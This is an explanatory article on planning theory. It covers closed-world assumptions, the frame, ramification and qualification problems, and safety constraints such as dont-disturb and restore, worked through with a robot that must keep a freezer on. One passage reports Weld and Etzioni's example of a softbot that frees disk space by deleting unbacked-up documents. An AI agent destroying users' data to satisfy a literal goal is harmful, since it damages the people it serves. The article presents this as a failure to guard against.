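# Closed-world assumptions, the frame problem and the limits of safety constraints in AI planning

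## Planning models, closed worlds and constraints on plans

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Many planners also accept constraints that a plan must respect along the way. Some of these are safety constraints. For example, a household robot may fetch whatever its owner wants, but it must leave the freezer on.

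While planning, the planner can check such a constraint only against its description of the world. It may certify that its plan never turns the freezer off, but whether this is true of the real freezer depends on what the description contains and on a few conventions planners use to fill in what it leaves out.

### A robot, a cable and a freezer

A robot stands in room A of a building and has to get to room C. The short route runs through B. A longer one runs through D and then E. The cable of a freezer lies across the floor of B, and a robot that enters a room with the cable in it switches the freezer off for good. Written out for a planner, the problem looks like this:

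```
rooms:          A, B, C, D, E
doors:          A-B, B-C, A-D, D-E, E-C (all work both ways)
fluents:        robot-at(x), cable-in(x), freezer-on
action:         move(x, y)
  precondition: robot-at(x), and a door between x and y
  effect:       robot-at(y), not robot-at(x);
                if cable-in(y), then also not freezer-on
initial state:  robot-at(A), cable-in(B), freezer-on
goal:           robot-at(C)
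constraint:     always freezer-on
```

A fluent is a fact or quantity in the model whose value can change as the robot acts. With five rooms, there are eleven facts: five of the form robot-at(x), five of the form cable-in(x), and freezer-on. A state specifies whether each is true or false, and is usually written as the set of facts that are true in it. No action in this model moves the cable, so cable-in never changes, but a fuller model might let the robot drag the cable into another room.

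An action has a precondition, which must hold before the robot can take the action, and effects, which are the changes it makes. The last effect of move is conditional. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) is the manual for the language in which much of the field has since written its planning problems. It specifies that a conditional effect occurs only if its condition held before the action, and that the action is possible either way. So the robot can enter either B or D, and only the consequences differ. The fluents and the actions, with their preconditions and effects, make up the domain model. The names alone (robot-at, cable-in, freezer-on, move) are its vocabulary.

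To predict the result of an action *a* in a state *s*, the planner removes the facts that the action makes false, adds those that it makes true, and copies the rest:

γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ del(*s*, *a*)) ∪ add(*s*, *a*)

For move(A, B) in the initial state, the set of facts to remove is {robot-at(A), freezer-on}, since cable-in(B) is true. For move(A, D) it is {robot-at(A)} alone. A plan is a finite sequence of actions, and applying them in order gives a trajectory, the sequence of states from the initial one to the last. The two obvious plans have these trajectories:

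| State | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | robot in A, freezer on | robot in A, freezer on |
| 1 | robot in B, freezer off | robot in D, freezer on |
| 2 | robot in C, freezer off | robot in E, freezer on |
| 3 | (already arrived) | robot in C, freezer on |

Both plans reach the goal. A planner that prefers short plans and has no constraints will send the robot through B. "Always freezer-on" is a trajectory constraint, which is a condition on the whole trajectory. It requires freezer-on to be true in every state, and the short route violates it at state 1.

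Nine states are reachable from the initial state. The freezer is on in only four of them, one each with the robot in A, D, E and C. These four states form a single chain, so every valid plan stays on the long route, and the shortest has three moves.

Adding freezer-on to the goal would also have ruled out the short route, but only because nothing in this model can turn the freezer on again. If the model included a switch, the robot could go through B, restart the freezer and reach C with the goal satisfied. The "always" constraint would still rule out that plan, because it requires the freezer to stay on throughout.

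So the planner takes the long route, and its certificate is correct, but it certifies only that a certain symbol belongs to each of four sets. Predicates are the named properties and relations from which a model builds its facts. *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a guide for people who build such models, warns that they "have no intrinsic meaning". A predicate's meaning depends on the initial state and on how actions affect the predicate. If freezer-on were renamed p17 throughout, the planner would return the same plan.

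### Four assumptions behind "closed world"

People often say that a planner like this one works in a closed world. The phrase covers at least four assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold: that unlisted facts are false, that unlisted effects do not occur, that unlisted objects do not exist, and that nobody else changes anything.

The initial state contains nothing about a cable in D, so the planner treats cable-in(D) as false. Otherwise it could not certify the long route. This is the closed-world assumption in its original sense, which concerns facts: whatever the description does not state to be true is false. Reiter (1977) formulated it in *On Closed World Data Bases* for systems that answer questions from a database. For example, a person who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that the flight does not connect those cities. Under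 the open-world assumption, the missing entry would leave it unknown whether the flight connects them.

Reiter shows how much the two conventions differ with a small table of four teachers and the three students they teach. For the query "who does not teach student B?", ordinary logic returns no names, because no entry states that anyone does not teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is the two teachers who have no entry for B, which is also what a person reading the table would say.

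The closed-world assumption shortens problem descriptions, because negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. Even the small freezer problem leaves eight of its eleven initial facts unwritten. PDDL therefore makes the assumption by default, and a modeller who does not want it has to declare the domain "open-world".

The drawback is that whoever writes the list must know everything the list is about. Reiter writes that leaving negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain", and his *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) gives a case where the presumption fails. Someone who does not know whether Air Canada flies directly from Vancouver to Chicago, and so enters nothing, has in effect recorded that it does not. Similarly, the missing entry for a cable in D looks the same whether somebody searched D and found no cable or nobody looked.

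The assumption can also lead to contradictions when knowledge is partial. Suppose the owner knows only that the cable is in B or in D. Neither cable-in(B) nor cable-in(D) follows from that sentence, so the closed-world assumption makes both false, which contradicts the sentence. Reiter proves that this never happens with consistent Horn databases, which have a restricted logical form. A plain list of true facts has that form, so the planner's initial state is safe from contradiction, although it can still be wrong.

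Planners handle the effects of actions differently, using a rule called persistence, under which a fluent keeps its value unless an action's listed effects change it. In the long route, freezer-on is true in state 1 only because the planner copied it from state 0 under this rule. Ghallab and colleagues build persistence into PDDL, and Reiter discusses it as the "STRIPS assumption", named after an early planner. Persistence is one answer to the frame problem, the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. Successor state axioms, introduced later, get the same result in ordinary logic.

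Reiter calls persistence "in some sense a dual" of the closed-world assumption. Under the closed-world assumption, a reasoner that cannot prove a positive fact concludes that it is false. Under persistence, a reasoner that cannot prove that a fact has stopped being true concludes that it is still true. With these two assumptions, the modeller does not have to list false facts or the facts that each action leaves unchanged.

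The two assumptions probably share a name because they are related, but they require different knowledge. A careful owner could search every room, list every cable correctly, and still not know that the door between E and C runs on the freezer's circuit and trips the fuse whenever it opens. Every fact in the initial state would then be true, but the list of effects would be incomplete, so the planner would wrongly carry freezer-on into state 3.

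The assumption about objects is called domain closure. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, states that the individuals in the database are "all and only the existing individuals". He separates this from the closed-world assumption and from the assumption that different names stand for different things. Planning adopted domain closure. In the standard setting, as Soutchanski (2026) describes it, only the finitely many objects named in advance can take part in actions and fluents, although in some realistic problems objects begin or cease to exist during planning. *Planning with Dynamically Changing Domains* (2025) finds the assumption even in conformant planning, where the planner lacks full knowledge of the initial state.

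Domain closure determines what "every" means in a constraint. If the owner writes "every freezer stays on", the planner applies the condition only to the freezers in its list. Suppose an unlisted second freezer stands in the cellar and its cable runs across D. The long route would switch it off without violating the constraint as the planner applies it. The closed-world assumption does not prevent this and, strictly, does not cause it either. It assigns "false" to facts that the model can express but does not state, and the model cannot express any fact about the second freezer. The same holds when the model lacks a fluent for some feature of the world, such as the temperature inside the freezer.

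The remaining assumption is that the robot is the only source of change. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides for a planning textbook, lists a static world, a single actor and no exogenous events among the premises of classical planning, the field's basic setting. An exogenous event is one that the robot's own actions do not cause, such as a cleaner unplugging the freezer while the robot is crossing E. A better description of move would have fixed the problem with the fuse, but even a complete description of move would not cover what the cleaner does.

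Nau grants that most real environments violate these premises, but considers the resulting prediction errors acceptable if they are infrequent and do not have severe consequences. Accepting such errors seems reasonable when they occasionally make a robot late, but it is a poor approach to safety constraints, which people write specifically for outcomes they consider severe.

Monitoring the plan as it runs gives only limited protection. Run-Plan, the simplest procedure in Nau's slides, checks that each action is still applicable before executing it, so a robot that has strayed into the wrong room will stop. But the precondition of move does not mention the freezer, so after the cleaner's visit the robot would carry on to C and Run-Plan would return success. Nau also describes procedures that compare the observed state with the predicted one. These would detect the change if the robot could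 observe the freezer from where it was, but only after the freezer was off.

### Side effects and unmodeled effects

A side effect is a change that results from carrying out a plan but is not part of the plan's goal. It may be harmless, like the robot's absence from A, which is a side effect of both routes. An unmodeled effect is a change that an action causes in the world but the domain model omits. The freezer stopping when the robot goes through B is a side effect but not an unmodeled effect, because the model lists it. The tripped fuse is both a side effect and an unmodeled effect.

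An effect can also be unmodeled without being a side effect. This would have happened if the goal had included a lit lamp in E and a motion sensor missing from the model had switched the lamp on as the robot came in.

A side effect need not be unforeseen, as an early use of the term in the PDDL manual shows. In the manual's example, moving a briefcase also moves its contents. An optional annotation marks the contents' arrival at the new place as a primary effect and their departure from the old place as a side effect. The annotation is advice to the planner not to move the briefcase merely to get something out of a room. The action's description includes both effects, so the planner predicts both.

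A constraint can rule out an action only if the planner predicts that the action will violate it. "Always freezer-on" rules out the move into B because the model lists that move's effect on the freezer. The constraint still permits the robot to go through the door with the fuse, since the model omits the effect this has on the freezer.

A planner that enforces a constraint guarantees that the constraint holds along the trajectory its model predicts. The guarantee extends to the world if the model has fluents for the relevant facts, describes every change to them, whatever the cause, and starts from a true description of the world. If any of these conditions fails, the freezer may well stay on, but the planner's check does not guarantee it.

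## The frame problem and its solutions, 1969 to 1997

After each action, the planner in the freezer problem copies every fact the action did not change into the next state. This rule is easy to program, but researchers worked from 1969 into the late 1990s to state it in logic and identify its assumptions.

### Why a logic of action needs statements of non-change

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the frame problem in 1969, in a paper on how a program could reason about actions in logic. They used the situation calculus, which describes a changing world in ordinary first-order logic. A situation is the point the world has reached after a sequence of actions. In the notation that later became standard, S0 is the initial situation and do(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. Each fluent takes a situation as an extra argument, so freezer-on(*s*) means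 the freezer is on in *s*. An effect axiom states what an action changes, for example that the robot is in D after it moves from A to D.

McCarthy and Hayes encountered the problem in an example about a phone call. A caller who has a telephone and a phone book looks up the number of someone who is at home, then dials it. Axioms describing what each step does were not enough to prove that the two people would end up in conversation, because they didn't imply that the caller still had the telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home. McCarthy and Hayes added both statements by hand and conceded that this was ad hoc.

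The proof failed because a conclusion follows in logic only if it holds under every interpretation that satisfies the axioms, and under some of those interpretations, looking up a number makes telephones disappear. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) explains that users of deductive logic must assume that any event may change any fact, unless they explicitly state otherwise.

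The same thing happens in the freezer problem. If the axioms for move list only what the action changes, they do not determine whether the freezer is still on after the robot enters D. The planner could not certify "always freezer-on" for any plan with at least one action, including the long route.

What is missing is a frame axiom, a statement that an action leaves a fluent unchanged. One of those needed here is:

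freezer-on(*s*) ∧ ¬cable-in(*y*, *s*) → freezer-on(do(move(*x*, *y*), *s*))

In words, if the freezer is on and there is no cable in *y*, the freezer is still on after the robot moves to *y*.

The difficulty is the number of such axioms. The freezer problem has eleven facts and ten moves, one in each direction through each of its five doors. Every move changes two facts, the robot's old and new positions. It leaves eight unchanged, the three other robot positions and the five cable facts. The eleventh, freezer-on, changes only if the robot enters a room with the cable in it. Each move therefore needs frame axioms for nine facts, and each fact needs two, one to keep it true if it was true and one to keep it false if it was false. That makes 180 frame axioms, compared with thirty statements of what the moves change.

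Variables shorten the list in this small problem, since one axiom can cover all the rooms, but the number of axioms still grows with the number of kinds of action and fluent. McCarthy and Hayes estimated it at *m* × *n* for *m* fluents and *n* actions. Brachman and Levesque's lecture slides, *Actions* (2005), give about twice that, because they count the true and false cases separately. A household robot might have 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fluent, with five kinds of action affecting each fluent. Of the 100,000 pairs of action and fluent, 5,000 would involve a possible change. The other 95,000 would need two frame axioms each, or 190,000 in total, and a new kind of action could add up to 2,000 more.

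In *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy described the frame problem as that of "avoiding having to state all the fluents that don't change". Having to state them has a safety advantage, though. If the modeller forgets a frame axiom, the planner cannot prove that some fluent persists, and at worst it rejects a safe plan. A modeller can still write a false frame axiom, such as one stating that the freezer stays on no matter which door the robot uses, but a colleague can read it and object.

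### The answer in STRIPS

In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced STRIPS, a planner that does not use frame axioms. As De Giacomo and Levesque describe it in *Progression and Regression Using Sensors*, STRIPS assumes that simple atomic facts represent everything known about a state and that an action adds and removes only the entries that change, as in the formula for γ(*s*, *a*). The modeller writes the thirty effects and none of the 180 frame axioms.

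McCarthy and Hayes had already sketched something similar. One of their proposals was to attach a group of fluents to a "frame" and describe an action by the fluents it changes, with all others presumed unchanged. This takes almost no extra work in a program, since entries stay in memory unless the program changes them. The program updates the parts of its description that an action affects and leaves the rest alone. Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*.

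This efficiency depends on allowing only atomic facts. A list of atomic facts cannot express "the cable is in B or in D", and it is unclear what an operator that moves the cable should add or delete. A logical description can express "or", which is one reason researchers kept looking for a solution in logic.

STRIPS also changed what happens when the modeller forgets an effect. If the modeller leaves out the cable's effect on the freezer, a planner using frame axioms has no proof either way about what happens in B. Under the STRIPS assumption, the planner copies freezer-on into the next state and certifies the short route, and nothing in the output distinguishes this certificate from a correct one.

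### Default reasoning and the Yale shooting problem

Researchers tried to represent persistence in logic by formalising what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the common sense law of inertia, the rule that an action does not change a given property unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions, because adding an axiom never removes an earlier conclusion. The entry's example is the rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. Later adding an exception for moving an object into a pot of paint would contradict that rule.

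Nonmonotonic logics allow a reasoner to withdraw conclusions when it learns more. McCarthy's version, circumscription, introduces a predicate for abnormal cases. If a fact holds before an event and is not abnormal with respect to that event, it holds afterwards. The reasoner then considers only minimal interpretations, meaning those whose abnormal cases have no proper subset that is the full set of abnormal cases in another interpretation. A conclusion follows if it holds in all of them.

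Hanks and McDermott, who were at Yale, tested this on an example so simple that everyone agrees about the right answer. A person is alive in S0. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. There are four axioms:

1. The person is alive in S0.
2. After a loading event, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, a shot kills the person, and the shot is abnormal with respect to the person's staying alive.
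4. Facts that are not abnormal with respect to an event persist through it.

No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the gun should stay loaded and the person should die. But consider the abnormal cases. The gun is loaded in S1, by axiom 2. If it is still loaded in S2, the shot is abnormal with respect to staying alive. If it is not loaded in S2, then waiting must have been abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. Every interpretation contains at least one of these two abnormal cases, and one is enough. This leaves two minimal interpretations:

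| Situation | Intended interpretation | Unintended interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| The one abnormal case | the shot ends the person's life | waiting unloads the gun |

The two models differ on whether the person is alive in S3, so the logic implies only that the person is either alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott show that Reiter's default logic and McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic give the same result, and that the situation calculus does not cause the problem.

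The freezer problem can produce the same ambiguity if the robot waits in A for a minute before it moves into B. Under one minimal interpretation, the cable stays where it is and the freezer goes off when the robot enters B. Under another, the cable disappears from B during the wait for no reason, and the freezer stays on. Both interpretations have the same number of abnormal cases. A planner that accepted any plan consistent with the constraint would send the robot through B, because the second interpretation satisfies the constraint.

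In the intended interpretation of the shooting, the abnormality happens later. Yoav Shoham therefore proposed preferring interpretations in which abnormal cases occur as late as possible, and Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription to express such an order. Hanks and McDermott accepted that this gives the right answer here, but thought that it undermined the original project, because circumscription was meant to be a general method that found the sensible conclusions automatically. Now somebody had to work out those conclusions first and then find an axiom to produce them. They also pointed out that the preference is not always right. If several years pass between the loading and the shot, it is reasonable to think that the gun is no longer loaded.

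Their stronger claim, that these logics are inherently incapable of this kind of reasoning, is open to doubt. A reviewer of the 1987 journal version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, questioned whether the four axioms described the problem correctly and called the claim "at best, unproved". The example does show that "assume that nothing else changes" is imprecise, because a reasoner can minimise change in more than one way, and some of those ways involve changes that nothing caused.

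### Reiter's successor state axiom

*The frame problem in the situation calculus* (Reiter 1991) gives a solution that needs no default reasoning. Its subtitle includes the phrase "a simple solution (sometimes)". The derivation below follows Brachman and Levesque.

Take any fluent F. Collect all the effect axioms that make it true into one condition P(*a*, *s*), and all those that make it false into another, N(*a*, *s*). The effect axioms then become:

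(1) P(*a*, *s*) → F(do(*a*, *s*))

(2) N(*a*, *s*) → ¬F(do(*a*, *s*))

Next, assume that these are all the ways in which an action can change F. Written as axioms, the assumption is:

(3) ¬F(*s*) ∧ F(do(*a*, *s*)) → P(*a*, *s*)

(4) F(*s*) ∧ ¬F(do(*a*, *s*)) → N(*a*, *s*)

Under axiom (3), if F was false and has become true, one of the listed causes for its becoming true was present. Axiom (4) is the corresponding condition for F becoming false. These are called explanation closure axioms, and they are frame axioms written in another form. Axiom (4), for example, is logically equivalent to F(*s*) ∧ ¬N(*a*, *s*) → F(do(*a*, *s*)), which means that if F holds and no listed cause for its becoming false is present, F still holds after action *a*.

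Together the four axioms give the successor state axiom:

F(do(*a*, *s*)) ≡ P(*a*, *s*) ∨ (F(*s*) ∧ ¬N(*a*, *s*))

So F holds after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it held already and the action does not make it false. For the "only if" part, suppose F holds afterwards. If F was false before, axiom (3) implies P. If F was true before, N must be false, since otherwise axiom (2) would imply that F is false afterwards. The "if" part follows from axiom (1) and the rewritten axiom (4).

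The derivation also requires that no action satisfy P and N for the same fluent at once, since F would then have to be both true and false. Finally, different action names must stand for different actions, because otherwise move(A, D) and move(A, B) could be the same action.

Nothing in the freezer model turns the freezer on, so P is always false for freezer-on. The only way to turn it off is to enter a room with the cable in it. The three successor state axioms of the whole model are:

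```
robot-at(z, do(a,s))  ≡  ∃x a = move(x,z)
                         ∨ ( robot-at(z,s) ∧ ¬∃y a = move(z,y) )

cable-in(z, do(a,s))  ≡  cable-in(z,s)

freezer-on(do(a,s))   ≡  freezer-on(s)
                         ∧ ¬∃x∃y ( a = move(x,y) ∧ cable-in(y,s) )
```

Successor state axioms replace all 180 frame axioms and the thirty effect statements. In general, a domain needs one successor state axiom per fluent, one precondition axiom per action, and the axioms about names. The length of a successor state axiom grows only with the number of actions that affect its fluent. The household robot would need 1,000 successor state axioms with about five causes each, instead of 190,000 frame axioms.

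The axioms also make a plan easy to check. To find out whether the freezer is on at the end of the long route, the planner replaces freezer-on in the last situation by the right-hand side of its axiom, which refers to the situation before, and repeats this until only the initial situation is left. This procedure is regression. For the long route, it yields:

freezer-on(S0) ∧ ¬cable-in(D, S0) ∧ ¬cable-in(E, S0) ∧ ¬cable-in(C, S0)

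All four parts are true in the initial state, the last three by the closed-world assumption. So the freezer is on at the end, and it was also on at each earlier step, because nothing in the model could have turned it back on. For the short route, regression yields a formula containing ¬cable-in(B, S0), which is false.

The solution depends on the assumption that the listed causes are all the causes. Under axiom (4), if the freezer was on and went off, then the robot had just moved into a room with the cable in it. This is hard to believe of a real freezer, which can also go off because of a power cut, a worn-out compressor, or someone unplugging it to use a vacuum cleaner. Axiom (4) is a stronger claim than a frame axiom for a single move, because it covers every action in the model, including any that the modeller adds later.

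De Giacomo and Levesque call this "a strong completeness assumption" and describe where it fails. A robot that opens a door in an empty building can conclude that the door stays open until the robot closes it, but not if other people are in the building. They propose giving each successor state axiom a guard, a condition under which the axiom applies. If the guard for the door axiom is "the robot is alone in the building", the axiom does not apply when other people are there, and the robot has to use a sensor. If the robot closes a door and later finds it open, it can infer that it is not alone.

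A guard of this kind would improve the freezer model, because the planner could no longer certify a plan while the cleaner was in the house. But when the guard's condition holds, the axiom still implies that the listed causes are complete. The modeller has to think of cleaners before excluding them, and the faulty fuse could still trip with nobody else in the building.

### Indirect effects and the ramification problem

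Completeness is harder to achieve when an action's effects cause further effects. The modeller may correctly describe what the robot does to a switch but overlook how the switch affects everything connected to it. The ramification problem is how to derive these indirect effects so that the modeller does not have to list them for every action.

Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, works through a small electric circuit with a battery, two switches and a light bulb. The bulb is lit if and only if both switches are closed, which the model expresses as a domain constraint, a formula that every possible state satisfies:

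sw1 ∧ sw2 ≡ light

At first, switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed and the bulb is dark. Someone flips switch 1. The action's only listed effect is that switch 1 is closed, and everything else persists. Both switches are now closed and the bulb is still dark, which violates the constraint.

Either of two single changes would repair the state: the lamp could light up, which is what actually happens, or switch 2 could spring open. Because both changes are equally small, a rule of changing as little as possible does not determine which one occurs. The constraint does not determine it either. *Causal Theories of Action and Change* (McCain and Turner, 1997) describes such a constraint as ruling out certain states without conveying anything about causes. *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (Lin, 1995) writes the causal direction into the model, for example by stating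 that the switch being up causes the lamp to be on.

Thielscher does this with causal relationships, such as "sw1 causes light if sw2". The reasoner first applies the action's direct effects and records them. It then looks for a relationship whose cause is in the record, whose condition holds and whose result is not yet true. It makes the result true, adds it to the record, and repeats the process until the state satisfies all the domain constraints. In the circuit, the record starts with sw1. The relationship applies, so the bulb lights up and the state satisfies the constraints. Switch 2 does not move because no relationship has that result.

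The record of what has just changed matters when two histories lead to the same intermediate state. Suppose a spring connects two switches so that they cannot both stay closed. Closing either switch should push the other open. The intermediate state has both switches closed in either case, so only the record determines which one should open.

In principle, a modeller could avoid all this by listing the indirect effects of each action by hand. Thielscher calculates that if one main switch belonged to *n* sub-circuits, each with its own switch and bulb, flipping it would need 2ⁿ⁺¹ separate descriptions, one for every combination of switch positions. With ten sub-circuits that is 2,048 descriptions, whereas twenty causal relationships, two per bulb, would be enough. A new domain constraint could also force the modeller to rewrite all the descriptions.

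Researchers disagreed about how much of the older idea of minimal change to keep. McCain and Turner's *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (1995) requires every change to have a cause, and its definition also guarantees the total change is minimal. Thielscher argues that some correct outcomes involve more change than necessary, and that a reasoner should accept them as long as every change has a cause.

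The freezer model already contains an indirect effect that its modeller worked out by hand. Presumably the robot catches the cable when it enters B, the plug comes out, and the freezer stops, but the model lists only the last step, as an effect of move. If the robot later learned to push chairs, and a chair could also pull out the plug, the modeller would have to list the effect on the freezer again for the new action, and forgetting it would create an unmodeled effect. With a fluent for the plug and the relationship "not plugged-in causes not freezer-on", any action listed as pulling out the plug would also turn off the freezer in the model. This makes omissions less likely, but it does not help with the faulty fuse, because the modeller cannot write a causal relationship for a connection that nobody knows about.

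Domain constraints are easy to confuse with safety constraints because both are conditions on every state, but a domain constraint describes which states are possible. If the owner entered "freezer-on" as a domain constraint, the model would contain no state in which the freezer was off. The planner might then infer that the robot cannot enter B, or it might treat the conflict as a ramification and infer that the cable moves out of the way when the robot comes in.

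### Missing preconditions and the qualification problem

The errors described so far come from changes that the model leaves out. A model can also predict changes that do not happen, because an action depends on a condition that the modeller did not list. The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition that an action depends on.

McCarthy and Hayes noticed this in their phone call example as well. Somebody may have torn the page out of the phone book or inked over the number. The telephone company may have printed the wrong number, or the line may be out of order. One can add each possibility to the axiom as a further condition, but one can always think of another. They tentatively suggested that the axiom instead state what *normally* happens, and that a reasoner rely on it unless it has information to the contrary.

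*Planning with Incomplete Information*, by Kakas, Miller and Toni, uses a car engine as an example. Turning the key starts the engine if there is petrol. If there is petrol at time 1 and someone turns the key at time 5, it follows that the engine is running at time 7. If someone also empties the tank at time 3, this no longer follows. Without the petrol condition, the model would predict a running engine in both cases.

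The same omission can defeat a safety constraint. Suppose the owner wants the robot to switch off the mains for a repair, and there is a petrol generator that can power the freezer in the meantime:

```
action: start-generator
  effect: generator-running
action: cut-mains
  effect: not mains-on;
          if not generator-running, then also not freezer-on
```

Under the constraint "always freezer-on", the planner has the robot start the generator and then cut the mains. In the model, the freezer is on in all three states. If the tank is empty, the generator does not start, and the freezer goes off as soon as the robot cuts the mains. The error is that start-generator lacks the condition "if there is petrol". The description of cut-mains is accurate, and nothing unexpected happens to the freezer.

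The faulty fuse and the empty tank make different axioms false in the derivation of the successor state axiom. The fuse makes axiom (4) false, because the freezer goes off without any of the listed causes. The empty tank makes axiom (1) false for generator-running, because the listed cause is present but the effect does not follow. A successor state axiom is correct only if its effect axioms are true and its list of causes is complete.

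Assuming that an action normally works is a sensible answer to the problem for someone making a phone call, who can try again if the call fails, but it is much less useful for a safety constraint. A planner that assumes the generator normally starts can conclude only that the freezer will probably stay on, but the owner has asked for a plan in which it always stays on.

### An assumption that logic cannot check

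The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved", which seems fair for logic-based AI. Philosophers use the name for a wider question. Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor asked how a reasoner with many beliefs could determine which ones it must reconsider after an action, when almost anything might be relevant. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) regards the philosophical objections under this name as "merely superficially related" to one another. Successor state axioms do not address the wider question, because they start from a fixed set of fluents and a list of what affects each one.

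With these solutions, a modeller can state in one line per fluent that the list of effects is complete, and a planner can reason with that assumption quickly. But whether the assumption is true depends on the world, and the planner has only the axioms. Suppose two houses are identical except that only one has the door that trips the freezer's fuse. The owners don't know about the fault, so they write the same domain model, and the planner certifies the long route for both houses. One of the certificates is wrong, but no method of reasoning from the axioms could find out which, because the axioms are the same for both houses.

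Checking the model for contradictions does not help either, because the claim that only the cable can cause the freezer to go off is consistent with the rest of the model whether or not it is true. An owner who finds the freezer off after the robot has been through E has evidence against the claim. If the freezer is still on after a hundred trips, that is some evidence for the claim, but the door may still blow the fuse for the first time on the next trip.

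## Safety constraints in planning languages, 1994 to 2006

A planner that can predict what an action will change can also reject actions that would change something it should leave alone. Weld and Etzioni (1994) built a planning method on this idea in *The First Law of Robotics*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

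"The First Law of Robotics" (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) uses as its main example a softbot, a program that acts on a computer's files much as a robot acts on physical objects. A user tells the softbot to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting LaTeX documents that had no backup. The plan satisfies the goal, which did not include keeping the documents.

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the planner a fuller theory of harm. A utility function, which ranks states of the world by how good they are, would require the planner to find the best plan instead of an acceptable one and, in the worst case, to examine every plan. Requiring a proof in temporal logic that each action was harmless also looked intractable. They settled on two kinds of constraint that express less about harm but fit easily into existing planners, and named them dont-disturb and restore.

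### The definitions of dont-disturb and restore

A dont-disturb constraint protects a condition at every step of the plan. The one for the softbot, with the predicate names slightly simplified, is:

dont-disturb( written-to-tape(*f*) ∨ file(*f*) )

The formula is correct without a "not" because it requires each document to be on tape or still exist as a file. Deleting a document without a backup makes both parts false.

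For the formal definition, let W0 be the description of the initial state and W*j* the description after the *j*-th of *n* actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every substitution θ:

if W0 ⊨ Cθ, then W*j* ⊨ Cθ

The substitution θ replaces the variables in C with particular objects, so the condition applies to each document separately. The symbol ⊨ means "implies".

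A dont-disturb constraint protects only what was true at the start. If it says that all of a user's files are to stay read-protected, and one is already readable, the softbot may leave that file as it is but must not make any other file readable. A plan with no actions therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so these constraints can never contradict one another. Ordinary constraints require a condition to be true over some interval, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of them is consistent.

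Even dont-disturb(P(*x*) ∧ ¬P(*x*)) is legal. Weld and Etzioni read it as an instruction not to change P for any object. Because no state satisfies both P(*x*) and ¬P(*x*), the definition gives this reading only if it is applied to each separately.

A restore constraint is weaker. It allows the agent to disturb a condition as long as the condition is true again at the end, and it gives way if the goal requires otherwise. Where G is the goal, the plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ:

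if W0 ⊨ Cθ, then W*n* ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Under a restore constraint, a softbot that uncompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards. Dont-disturb constraints take priority over the goal, which takes priority over restore constraints. If a freezer's owner asked a robot to switch the freezer off for defrosting, the robot would refuse under dont-disturb(freezer-on) and obey under restore(freezer-on).

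### Four ways to deal with a threat

Weld and Etzioni's planner works backwards from the goal. It picks a subgoal that the plan does not yet achieve and looks for an action that would achieve it. Before adding the action, it compares each of the action's effects E with each constraint C by computing violation(E, C), the condition under which E would make C false. For instance, violation(¬P, P ∨ Q) is ¬Q, because making P false does no damage as long as Q is true. If the result is "false", E cannot conflict with C. Otherwise the planner has to choose one of four repairs:

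- Disavow: if E was already true in the initial state, the planner adds the action without further conditions.
- Confront: if the action has E as an effect only when some condition S holds, the planner adds the action together with a new subgoal, that S be false when the agent executes it.
- Evade: the planner adds the action together with steps that make violation(E, C) false once the action is done.
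- Refuse: the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to achieve the subgoal.

To free disk space, the softbot might consider deleting paper.tex. Deletion would mean that paper.tex is no longer a file, and the violation test returns "paper.tex is not on tape". The planner cannot disavow the threat, because paper.tex was a file at the start, and it cannot confront it, because the effect is unconditional. It can either refuse the deletion or evade the harm by copying the file to tape first.

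In the freezer problem, the planner starts from the goal robot-at(C) and might first consider the move from B to C. That move would switch off the freezer if the cable were in C, so the planner confronts the threat by requiring that the cable not be there, which the initial state already satisfies. The robot must then get to B, but every move into B switches off the freezer while the cable is there, and no action can move the cable. The planner therefore backtracks and finds the move into C from E. If the robot could pull the cable out of B from the doorway, confronting the threat would work and the short route would be safe.

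Weld and Etzioni's rule for disavowing seems too permissive. Suppose the tape starts blank and the user wants it blank at the end. The softbot copies paper.tex to tape, deletes the file and then erases the tape. Now paper.tex is not on tape, but it wasn't in the initial state either, so the planner may disavow the threat. The plan leaves neither the file nor a backup, which the formal definition of dont-disturb forbids. The planner could avoid this by disavowing only when the constraint itself, and not just the effect, was already false at the start.

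The test is fast. Each call takes time proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of facts in the action's effects and *c* is the length of the constraint in a standard form. Refusing takes constant time, disavowing takes time linear in the size of the initial state, and confronting takes time linear in the size of S. Evading takes as long as one step of regression. It is harder to estimate how many more plans the planner will examine. Refusals remove branches from the search, but the planner may then have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or it may never halt.

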